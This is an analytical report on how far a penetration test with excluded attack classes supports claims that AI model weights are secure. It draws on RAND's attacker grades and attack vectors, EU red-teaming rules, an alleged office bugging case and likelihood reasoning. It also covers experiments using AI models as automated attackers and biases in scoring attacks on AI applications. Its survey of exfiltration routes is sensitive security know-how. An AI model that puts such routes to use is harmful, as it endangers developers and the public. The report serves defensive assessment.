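# What a Failed Penetration Test Shows When the Strongest Attacks Were Excluded

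## Model weights, penetration tests and grades of attacker

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within agreed limits, to find its weaknesses. Companies that train large AI models commission these tests for the usual business reasons and to find out whether an outsider could copy the model. Suppose a developer hires a skilled team that works for some weeks, fails to reach the model's weights and writes a report. In the scope section, the testers note that they did not use unknown software flaws, plant hardware, go near the buildings or approach staff. The written limits on the test, known as the rules of engagement, forbade all of these. There are usually good legal and practical reasons for such limits.

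The developer can truthfully say that the testers failed to steal the weights. The claim that nobody can steal them goes well beyond that result. So does the claim that a foreign intelligence service could not, because an intelligence service would have all the means that the testers were not allowed to use. The tested attacker is the one the team imitated, with the means it was allowed. The target attacker is the one the developer's security claim is about. It is hard to work out how far evidence about the tested attacker bears on the target attacker.

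### What a thief of weights gets

A large AI model consists of a fairly compact design, called the architecture, and an enormous list of numbers, called the weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, studied the weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* because they embody nearly everything expensive about a model: the computation, the data and the refinements of method. The study cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the architecture, which he may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

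A developer cannot recall stolen weights. The original file stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can make any number of copies. The developer's controls on misuse, such as monitoring users and closing accounts, work only on its own servers, and the thief runs the model elsewhere. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and it cites press reports on models from Meta and Mistral. A company that has overrated the security of its passwords can issue new ones, but weights have no equivalent remedy, which is why a mistaken assurance about their security is so damaging. The size of the file does help the defender, because the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and moving that much data out of a building or across a network is easier to spot than moving a password.

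### Four kinds of assessment

People use the word "tested" of several quite different exercises, and the useful way to tell them apart is by what the assessors observe.

Penetration testers observe a running system and what they manage to do to it, and their main product is a list of weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a test to a visit to the doctor for a blood pressure or cholesterol check. According to NCSC guidance, in a copy hosted by Cybertzar, a well-scoped test can give confidence that, at the time of the test, the tested products were configured according to good practice and the tested components had no common or publicly known vulnerabilities. This assurance doesn't cover unpublished flaws, even when the rules of engagement are permissive.

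A red team imitates a particular attacker pursuing a goal, such as copying the weights, often without the defenders' knowledge. It can therefore test the defenders as well as the system, by observing whether they notice the intrusion, how long that takes and what they do next.

In a design review, reviewers read diagrams, source code and access permissions, and reason about how the system would withstand attacks without carrying any out. They can consider a bribed engineer or a tampered-with server as easily as a stolen password. But they rely on the builders' description of the system, which is sometimes wrong.

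Compliance auditors compare the developer's controls with a published standard and collect evidence that each control exists. Such an audit can establish that the company logs every access to the weights, but the auditor may have no evidence about whether those logs would reveal a competent spy.

### RAND's grades of attacker and levels of security

A security claim that describes the attacker only as "a capable state" is too vague. RAND interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their input to define five grades of attacker, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). The figures below come from RAND's definitions and are rough upper limits for a single operation.

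| Grade | Who | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person with some tools of their own | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Several months | Up to $1 million for the outside group |
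| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

An OC5 operation also draws on a state's infrastructure and access built up over decades, on legal cover, and on the interception of communications networks. Only a handful of operations get this support, whereas RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The budgets probably understate both grades' capabilities. RAND warns against judging an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch, since a state that already owns the tools pays little extra to use them again.

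Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five grades. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3. The wording is more cautious for higher levels, and SL5 describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought RAND's measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder OC5.

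RAND lists minimum measures for each level, and the four kinds of assessment appear among them as separate items. SL1 has internal reviews, and SL2 has mandatory external ones. SL3 adds continuous penetration testing, tests of physical access, compliance with an American government standard for protecting sensitive information, and a well-funded outside red team that sees the design and the code and also tests insider threats. SL4 adds red-teamers with experience of intelligence agencies and attempts to get the weights out. The testers in the opening case did not test buildings or staff, so the developer has not yet completed the testing RAND lists for SL3, the level that concerns criminals and disgruntled employees.

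The grades say how much an attacker has to work with. For what attackers do, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning individual methods that bring someone closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example)
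- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence

Attackers can often reach the weights through any one of several categories of method, and RAND is firm that spending more on one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a developer with excellent passwords may still be exposed through a contractor who can be bribed.

RAND has since applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the five attacker grades and the nine categories and identifies 44 vectors for stealing these insights, 38 of them inherited from the work on weights. The six new ones include questioning staff under a pretext and reading a screen over someone's shoulder, because a person can pass on an insight in a short conversation but not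 terabytes of numbers. A test aimed at the weights may not examine the theft of insights at all.

### The four excluded classes

What the testers in the opening case could not do falls into four classes. RAND does not use the same four headings, so fitting these classes into its scheme takes some work.

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. RAND lists zero-days under the category of running unauthorised code, and separates attackers who find or buy individual ones from attackers with direct access to them at scale. Monitoring software and a couple of extra barriers may stop someone with two zero-days, but someone with fifty can defeat the monitoring software and then the barriers. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At the time of the study, individual zero-days sold for between $10,000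 and $2.5 million. RAND had earlier estimated that, after a developer of attack tools found a zero-day, it took a median of five years for an outside party to detect it.

An implant is hidden hardware or software placed in a system, sometimes before delivery, to give lasting access. RAND's closest entries are mostly supply chain attacks through equipment or third-party code. Deliberate backdoors in access control products and tampering with the supply chain of machine-learning tools also belong here, though RAND lists them in other categories.

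Close access means an operation that needs someone or something physically near the target. It covers all seven of RAND's vectors for unauthorised physical access, from a USB stick left in the car park to a military takeover. Wiretaps and side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's electrical or acoustic leakage, are mostly close access too, although RAND lists them under nontrivial access and some versions work remotely. The equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that lets its owner control a device remotely.

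Recruitment is persuading, paying or coercing a person with legitimate access to help the attacker. It corresponds to RAND's human intelligence category. RAND places phishing, where an employee falls for a false message, with the theft of credentials instead. According to RAND, recruitment is easier than most people assume because recruiters need not reveal who they work for. For example, a recruiter could appear to share an employee's belief that AI companies should be more open.

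RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation of each grade would be to succeed with each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of the scores for the excluded classes.

| Excluded class | RAND's vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
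| Zero-days | Direct access at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Implants | Services and equipment in use | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Implants | Third-party code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Implants | Deliberate backdoors in access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Close access | Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Close access | Portable devices left for staff to find | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Close access | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
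| Close access | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Recruitment | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Recruitment | Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The experts assumed a victim with the security of an average technology company, roughly SL1, and a serious AI developer should do better than that. They also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remained, so their scores are not the odds of losing the weights. The scores are also rounded opinions from 2024. The experts disagreed most about vectors outside ordinary digital security (physical access, supply chains, human intelligence) and about the two strongest grades of attacker, and the rules of engagement remove direct evidence in much the same area.

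Even so, the table shows that the exclusions in the opening case matter even to a company that does not fear foreign states. On the sorting above, the four excluded classes cover 20 of RAND's 38 vectors, and seven of those 20 score 4 for OC3. Criminal groups buy zero-days and bribe employees. Nine vectors in the table score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for some state grade (RAND's text gives eight), and all but one of the nine are in the excluded classes. The exception is model extraction, which tries to work out the weights from the model's answers. A test under these rules therefore leaves out nearly everything that RAND considers out of reach for criminals and feasible for states, along with a good part of what criminals can do.

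States also combine zero-days, supply-chain attacks, close access and human agents in a single operation. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, used at least four zero-days. According to press reports that RAND cites, its makers attacked five vendors beforehand and set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant, where he delivered the malware on a USB device.

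The testers in the opening case do not fit any one of RAND's grades. They may be at least as skilled as an OC3 team, but the rules deny them things that a real OC3 team would use. The scale still shows an asymmetry between success and failure, because RAND defines each grade to include all the capacities of the grades below. If a weak attacker reaches the weights, a stronger one could have done so too. But a weak attacker's failure does not imply that a stronger one would fail, because the stronger attacker often has better tools for the same routes and has other routes that the failed attempt did not test. Whether the failure should still raise one's confidence somewhat is a question of probability.

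## Which attacks testers leave out, and why

Different people add limits to a penetration test over months of planning, for different reasons. A lawyer may rule out bribery in the contract long before an engineer decides that a zero-day would cost too much.

AI developers publish little about how they settle these limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers let outside assessors see non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Banking regulators have written down their rules, so the process is easier to study in banks.

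The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant banks to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, according to a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). In threat-led tests, the testers imitate attackers whom intelligence analysts consider likely. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers the scope and method of each phase and the use of a bank's own staff as testers. The European Central Bank (ECB) has built DORA's testing requirements into a longer handbook, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), whose name stands for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming. The ECB wrote it with banks in mind, but any kind of organisation can use it. The Bank of England runs a similar scheme called CBEST.

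### From the threat to the signed rules

A bank preparing for a TIBER-EU test first lists its critical functions (ten at most, as a rule of thumb), the computer systems behind each one, and at least one "flag" per system, an objective that the testers must try to reach. An AI developer doing the same might put a harmless marker file beside its model weights, and the flag would be to copy that file out of the building. The bank's management body should approve the list, which is due within six months of the notice that starts the process.

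The testers may enter through any part of the bank's own infrastructure, but testing equipment that a supplier runs is harder to arrange. The ECB recommends that banks make sure their service contracts allow testing on the supplier's infrastructure, or add such a clause to future contracts, which suggests that many existing contracts lack one. An AI developer that rents its servers would have the same problem, because it cannot authorise an attack on a cloud company's machines. If the cloud company refuses, those machines are excluded from the test before anyone has discussed which methods to use.

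In both the EU scheme and the British one, which is set out in the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, detailed research on likely attackers comes after scoping. National authorities in the EU may provide a general report on threats to the financial sector at the start, but they do not have to, so a bank can decide which systems to test before anyone has studied who would attack them.

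An outside intelligence firm then spends four to six weeks studying likely attackers and drafting scenarios, from which the bank selects at least three. The ECB wants these to rest on real cases and on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible". One of the three may be a "scenario-X", which can use techniques that nobody has yet seen. Relying on real cases is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it favours attacks that victims have detected. Analysts can't base a scenario on an operation that no victim detected, and the attackers at the top of RAND's scale are the most likely to run such operations.

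The testers' contract must list what they may not do. The ECB's examples include "blackmail; threatening or bribing employees", destroying equipment without authority, and entering systems outside the scope. Before the attack begins, the testers spend two or three weeks writing a test plan. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the plan must set out which techniques they may and may not use, including the ethical limits on deceiving people. Both the control team, the small group inside the bank that knows about the test, and a test manager from the supervising authority must approve the plan.

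The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008), published by the American standards body NIST, describes the rules of engagement in similar terms. The rules constrain testers but also authorize them to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission. That authority matters as much as the constraint, because breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries. A tester who goes beyond the signed rules risks prosecution, a risk that a spy has already accepted.

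The testers then have at least 12 weeks for the attack itself, compared with the year that RAND allows for an OC4 operation. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and work without the "moral, ethical and legal boundaries" that bind testers. It also states that a TIBER-EU test does not end in a pass or a fail.

### Where each excluded class drops out

| Excluded class | Where it tends to drop out | Main reasons | What a real attacker gains | What the test never observes |
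|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | Choice of tools, or a ban by the client | Price, risk to live systems, loss of the tool once used | Entry to a fully patched machine | Whether the inner defences hold after a patched machine falls |
| Implants | Scoping | Suppliers' consent, harm to their other customers, time | Access that is in place before the defenders start looking | Whether anyone would notice altered equipment or code |
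| Close access | Test plan | Trespass law, danger to testers and guards, landlords' consent | Contact with machines and conversations that no network reaches | How guards and staff respond, and what they overlook |
| Recruitment | Contract | Laws on bribery and blackmail, harm to employees | A genuine login and inside knowledge | Whether staff would refuse or report an approach |

Written rules support only part of this table. They are clearest on recruiting insiders, where the ECB gives bribery, threats and blackmail as examples of what a contract should forbid. Subject to legal advice, testers may still deceive people with false emails, telephone calls and ruses in person, such as posing as a courier. The ECB also mentions placing people inside the organisation "under various guises to gather intelligence".

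The ECB does not give its reasons for the ban, but they are easy to infer. Bribery and blackmail are illegal in most places, and a company can consent to attacks on its own systems but not to pressure on an employee over his debts. If an employee accepted a realistic fake bribe, the company would also have to decide whether to dismiss him for a betrayal it had arranged.

A phishing test can show that very few staff fall for false messages without giving any evidence about the defences against an employee who sells access. Training or a hardware security key may prevent employees from mistakenly typing a password into a false website, but selling access is deliberate. The relevant defences are rules that require two people to approve a transfer, limits on what any one person can reach, and colleagues who report odd behaviour.

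Close access is optional under TIBER-EU. The ECB allows testers to breach physical security to "gain access to the network or plant a device" if the bank formally consents and the testers stay within the law. According to the ECB's guidance on test plans, only some national versions of the scheme include such methods. So when a developer's test report lists physical approach as forbidden, the developer quite possibly could have allowed it and chose not to. That choice can be reasonable, because guards may be armed, the police may arrive, and a data centre often has a landlord and other tenants who never agreed to take part. These reasons are inferred, since the ECB sets conditions on physical entry but doesn't explain why clients decline it.

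Whether testers can use hardware implants depends on when someone has to plant them. The ECB lists "planting hardware Trojans for remote network persistence" among the things a red team might do, so a tester who gets into an office can leave a small computer behind a printer. Tampering with a server before it reaches the customer is much harder to include, because the customer can't authorise an attack on the factory or the shipping company. The ECB provides for tests that involve several organisations, and if a technology supplier takes part, at least one scenario should cover the supplier's systems. But it recommends keeping the number of parties small, because the work of coordinating them grows quickly.

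Even if a supplier agreed to take part, altering widely used software to reach one customer would expose all the others, and one customer cannot consent on behalf of the rest. A test that starts after the servers are running also comes too late to imitate tampering in the warehouse. These points are again inferences, but they follow from what a supply chain attack is.

Testers leave out zero-days mostly for economic reasons. The written rules do little to explain the omission, since the ECB's examples of forbidden acts don't include zero-days and scenario-X seems to leave room for them. A commercial testing firm that bought a zero-day at the prices RAND found might be able to use it only once before the client's staff learned of it. Finding a new flaw takes skilled people an unpredictable amount of time, and the testers have a deadline. A new exploit may also crash the machine it attacks,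 and an unexpected crash of a live system is one of the main dangers that the ECB tells banks to manage. In the case that opened this report, the rules forbade zero-days, but the test might well have gone the same way without the ban, because the testers might not have had a zero-day to use.

Banks have a partial remedy for all four classes. The ECB lets them give stuck testers some help, such as a login, though this help has its own limits. After the attack, the testers and defenders also work through it together in an exercise called purple teaming. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) includes "issues that could not be tested" among the subjects for this exercise. A bank that follows this suggestion will at least have a list of what the testers left out, but most of what it learns about those items will be the participants' opinions.

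### Why a government tester might hold back

A developer worried about foreign intelligence services might ask its own government to run the test. Government hackers may well have the zero-days and implants that a commercial firm lacks, but they may be unwilling to use them on a friendly network.

An attack can leave a copy of itself behind. To exploit a zero-day, the attacker has to send the target machine input that triggers the flaw. A well-monitored network may record that input and keep a copy of any program that runs as a result. An analyst who studies these records can work out the flaw and report it to the software's maker, who then fixes it for everybody, including the foreign targets against whom the agency was using it. Something similar happened after researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010 and analyzed it, and Microsoft patched the Windows flaws it exploited. The agency could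 therefore lose the use of a zero-day that might otherwise have stayed undetected for years.

Ordinary testing rules make exposure more likely. The ECB asks testers to give the control team their domain names, the digital fingerprints of their files and other signs of the attack in advance where possible, so the team can tell the test apart from a real intrusion. The testers also log everything they do and later replay the attack with the defenders. These steps help a bank learn from the test, but an intelligence agency that followed them with a secret tool would teach a private company's staff to recognise it, some of whom will eventually work elsewhere.

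The ECB's disclosure rules are written down, and it is well understood how using a tool exposes it. The claim that agencies hold tools back from friendly tests is an inference from their incentives, and an agency would have good reason to keep any such decision secret. The inference could be wrong in a particular case. An agency might consider a leading model's weights important enough to risk exposing a tool. It might also attack an isolated copy of the developer's systems, where only people with security clearances see the recordings, although it would then learn nothing about how the defenders of the real network behave. Unless the agency says what kinds of tool it used, the developer does not know whether it faced a state's full capability or skilled government staff using public software.

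Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that teams from the US intelligence community attack the infrastructure of leading AI companies. Their main worry is secret tampering with models, but an attacker has to get past many of the same defences to alter a model as to steal one. The intelligence teams would try to access training data, computing clusters and development pipelines. Specialist private firms would separately try to corrupt models, because few teams are good at both. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or those designated as critical infrastructure.

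Banerjee and Aarne do not say which tools the intelligence teams would use, or whether the teams could tamper with deliveries or approach staff. They want the government to classify the results and share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. Classification might make an agency more willing to use its better tools, since fewer people would see them. It would also make it harder for outsiders to find out whether the agency had used them.

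### Limited testers who succeeded

Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97, a classified exercise that the US Department of Defense ran in 1997, as a precedent for their proposal. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) simulated coordinated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. By their account, the exercise showed that existing defences were inadequate even against fairly unsophisticated attacks, and it led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

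The restriction made this result more persuasive. The team had used what anyone could get, so nobody could object that only the NSA was capable of such an attack.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO-19-128, 2018) that military testers using relatively simple tools and techniques took control of weapon systems under development and largely escaped detection. GAO cautioned that the vulnerabilities known to the Department of Defense were probably a fraction of the total, because the department had not tested every programme and its tests did not reflect the full range of threats. The developer's test in the opening case also left out some threats, but here the testers got in. Their success proved that the systems were weak but did not reveal how many other weaknesses a better-equipped attacker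 would find.

Testers of British banks still find basic faults that can be exploited without a zero-day. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which draws together findings from recent CBEST assessments, lists faults including overly permissive access controls and passwords stored in plain text, as reported in American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* (2025). Staff were also open to manipulation by people trying to discover passwords or token codes.

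We can't infer a success rate from these examples. Eligible Receiver is famous because the red team won, and the exercise probably would not have led to a new military command if the team had lost. The Bank of England publishes common weaknesses but not how many firms kept the testers out. A leading AI developer in 2026 may also be much better defended than a military network was in 1997. The cases do show that testers can do serious damage under tight restrictions, so a test with exclusions is still worth running.

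### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The Associated Press describes the criminal complaint in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. According to the complaint, on 30 September OpenAI found an audio recorder concealed in toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a conference-room television. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted. Cameras elsewhere in the office allegedly showed the engineer near the room half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to access it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it recorded him entering and checking behind the television.

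OpenAI dated the recording device's installation to about 28 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). The engineer had worked there since July 2025. Prosecutors say meetings in the room often covered confidential matters such as research and product plans. Investigators allegedly found that a chatbot account tied to the engineer's spouse contained prompts about how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card.

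These are allegations, and the engineer is presumed innocent. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the case, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). AP notes that the complaint does not detail what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room would threaten plans and research ideas more than weights.

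If the prosecutors' account is accurate, a penetration test over the network would probably have missed the device. A recorder that draws its power from a television and stores sound on a memory card need not send anything across the company's network. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this one transmitted, but if it did, a survey of wireless signals might have picked it up.

A red team with permission to enter the building might have found the recorder while looking for somewhere to hide its own, but only by luck. It could more reliably have tested the weakness that the complaint describes by trying to get into an executive meeting room without authority, leaving a device there, and timing how long it took anyone to find it. To make this realistic, the client would have had to give a tester an ordinary staff badge, because the accused already worked at the company and didn't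 need to talk their way past reception.

Someone reviewing the office's design might have noticed that a room used for confidential meetings had no camera, and a compliance auditor might have checked whether the company recorded who entered it, but neither would normally look behind the television.

In a technical sweep, specialists search a room for hidden microphones by hand and with instruments. Penetration tests don't usually include sweeps, and a sweep detects only what is in the room that day. OpenAI has not explained publicly what led its staff to the recorder, so the discovery is not evidence for any particular method. The device had been there for about two days. If OpenAI's installation date is right, a sweep on the previous Friday would have found nothing.

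## How much a failed attack should change one's belief

How much a failed attack should reassure the developer depends on how likely the attack was to fail even if the system was weak. Similarly, a search that turns up no microphone is good evidence that a bare room has none, but poor evidence in a cluttered office, where the searchers could easily have missed one.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose an attack is five times as likely to fail against a secure system as against a weak one. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 5, and someone who initially thought the system was equally likely to be secure or weak should now give odds of five to one that it is secure. If the attack was equally likely to fail against either kind of system, the ratio is 1 and the failure should not change anyone's belief.

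### A worked example

The developer in the opening case has to consider three hypotheses, because its system might resist the tested attacker but not a state attacker. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Belief before the test | Chance that the testers find no way in | Belief after they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system falls to the tested attacker, and so to a state as well | 50% | 20% | 16.7% |
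| It resists the tested attacker but falls to a state | 45% | 100% | 75% |
| It resists both | 5% | 100% | 8.3% |

Under the first hypothesis, the system has a weakness that the permitted methods could exploit, but the team has a 20 percent chance of missing it. Under the other two, there is no such weakness, so the team is certain to fail. Multiplying each prior belief by the chance of failure under that hypothesis gives 10, 45 and 5 percent. These add up to 60 percent, the overall chance that the team finds nothing. Dividing each product by 60 percent gives the last column.

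Belief that the system resists the tested attacker therefore rises from 50 percent to 83 percent, and belief that it resists a state attacker rises from 5 percent to 8.3 percent.

Even this small second increase occurs only because the first hypothesis, that the testers could break into the system, has become less likely, which makes both of the others more likely. The testers were certain to fail whether or not a state could get in by other means, so their failure doesn't help decide between those two. The odds between them therefore remain nine to one in favour of the state being able to get in.

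For the same reason, repeating the test soon stops helping. If a second team with the same 20 percent chance of a miss fails independently of the first, belief that the system resists a state rises to 9.6 percent, and a third failure raises it to 9.9 percent. More failures cannot raise it above 10 percent, because they only reduce belief in the first hypothesis and leave the odds between the other two at nine to one. A developer who claims 50 percent confidence that the system resists a state after such a test must have got most of that confidence elsewhere, perhaps from a design review.

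A developer who worries about attacks by states still has good reason to run the test. In this example the testers had a 40 percent chance of getting in, and if they had succeeded, belief that the system resists a state would have dropped to zero.

### Mayo's severity requirement

The example depends on prior beliefs that nobody can measure. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo offers a standard that doesn't need them. Under her severity requirement, a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if the claim were false.

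If an attacker could get in using the permitted methods, the testers would have had an 80 percent chance of finding out. This makes the test a reasonably severe check on the claim that such an attacker cannot get in, although a one-in-five chance of a miss is uncomfortable when the developer cannot recall stolen weights.

The claim that a state cannot get in could be false because the system has ordinary weaknesses, which the testers would again have had an 80 percent chance of exposing. It could also be false because a state could get in, but only with a zero-day or a bribed engineer, and the testers had no chance of showing that. This second possibility is what separates a state from the tested attacker, so the test was not a severe test of the claim about states.

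In the probability calculation, the move from 5 percent to 8.3 percent is weak support for the claim about states, but by Mayo's standard the claim has no support yet, because nobody has looked where it is most likely to be false. Mayo's standard is safer for a developer writing a security claim, since a reader who learns that a test "increased confidence" in resistance to states will probably imagine an increase larger than 3.3 percentage points. Both approaches require knowing the chance that the testers would miss a real weakness.

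### Why else the testers might have failed

Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024) covers several reasons why a failed attack can be misleading. The simplest is that the testers had too little time. Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the study of model weights, said that nobody should conclude from a hacker's failed 30-minute attempt that a system will be safe from Russia for five years. Testers may also lack talent, money, tools or the right mixture of skills.

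Testers will also be caught if the security team receives reports of what they are doing. Nevo also thinks that most red teams have the wrong incentives, because their pay seldom depends on whether they succeed. Some organisations had told him that their testers always got in but that the defenders always detected them. He was unimpressed, because clients often judge testers on how far they get, which gives the testers little reason to hide.

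Commercial evaluation budgets can be very small. In the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson (2020) recalls having two person-weeks to help evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses. He suggests judging a new product roughly by whether capable, motivated people have attacked it enough, and then asks how to define "enough".

All these problems make a miss more likely, so a failed attack is less informative. With the same invented prior beliefs as before, the effect looks like this.

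| Chance that the testers miss a real weakness | Belief that the system resists the tested attacker | Belief that it resists a state |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 83% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 67% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 53% | 5.3% |

If a team had a 90 percent chance of missing a weakness, its failure to find one is almost no evidence that the system is safe, even from ordinary criminals. The report of such a test might look just like the report of a good one, since in both cases the testers found no way in.

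### Measuring how often an attacker misses

One way to estimate the chance that an attacker will miss a weakness is to have the attacker try repeatedly to break into a system with known weaknesses. People are too expensive for this and remember their previous attempts, but an AI model can start afresh every time.

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran 400 penetration tests in March 2026, 100 with each of four models. The target was a server with three deliberate weaknesses. Its web shop's search function passed database commands straight through to the database (SQL injection), its remote login had a weak password, and its file server let anyone in and held a file of credentials. In each test, the model proposed a command and a program ran it and returned the output, for up to 25 turns.

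| Model | Runs that exploited all three services | Runs that exploited none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 21 |

The server was highly vulnerable, so every run that exploited nothing was a miss. The qwen model missed in 21 of 100 runs, mostly because it stopped within three turns. Gemini's eight misses had a trivial cause. The server didn't respond to the usual check for whether a machine is on, so the scanning tool reported that it seemed to be down, and the model stopped instead of trying the option that skips this check. Anyone who saw only one of those eight runs might have concluded that the server was well defended.

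These rates do not carry over to a skilled human team or a leading developer's network, because the weaknesses were easy ones and the models were small or fairly old. But the experiment shows that an attacker's failure rate can be high for reasons unrelated to the defences.

Claude's 31 misses came instead from overloaded servers at Anthropic, which returned errors for 91 of the 1,135 calls to the model during the experiment. The software recorded these errors as refusals, and an earlier draft of the paper reported that Claude had declined to attack in 42 percent of runs. When Erdem read the full logs, he found no refusals. The errors had cut short 39 runs. Claude exploited all three services in each of the 58 runs without an error. The 61 percent success rate therefore reflects the overloaded servers as well as Claude, and is poor evidence of how often Claude would miss a weakness when the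 servers were working normally.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a related bias in automated attacks on AI applications, where software scores each response as a successful or failed attack. The software cannot score some responses, for example because the provider blocked them or the model partly complied. Noumi and colleagues report that testing tools routinely record these cases as failed attacks, and they confirmed this in their own evaluation of one tool, PyRIT. They expect successful attacks to produce more unscoreable responses than unsuccessful ones. If so, the error makes the target look safer than it is.

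Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, but the scorer cannot judge 10 of the successes and 8 of the failures. Counting the unjudged attacks as failures gives a success rate of 10 percent, half the true rate. Excluding them gives about 12 percent, which is still too low. An accurate report would give a range of 10 to 28 percent, because anywhere from none to all of the 18 unjudged attacks could have succeeded.

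Noumi and colleagues show that attacks the scorer cannot judge multiply its likelihood ratio by (1 − u₁)/(1 − u₀), where u₁ is the share of successful attacks it cannot judge and u₀ is the share of unsuccessful ones. With the invented example's shares of 50 percent and 10 percent, a ratio of 3 drops to about 1.7. They recommend recording "unscoreable" as a separate outcome. Human testers could do the same when an expired login or a blocked address stops an attack before it has properly begun.

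### What a run of failures can rule out

One failed attack may prove little, but repeated failures can put an upper limit on the success rate. By the statistical rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit is about 3/n after n independent trials without a success, or about 3 percent after a hundred such trials.

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher success rate would make n failures in a row even less likely. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 5 percent, so the limit is about 3/n.

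After 300 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 1 percent. After ten, it is 26 percent by the exact formula, or 30 percent by the shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of failures. For a developer who has commissioned only one penetration test, the exact limit is 95 percent. Each password the testers tried can't be counted as a separate failure, because the rule requires independent trials and these attempts share the same people, tools and ideas.

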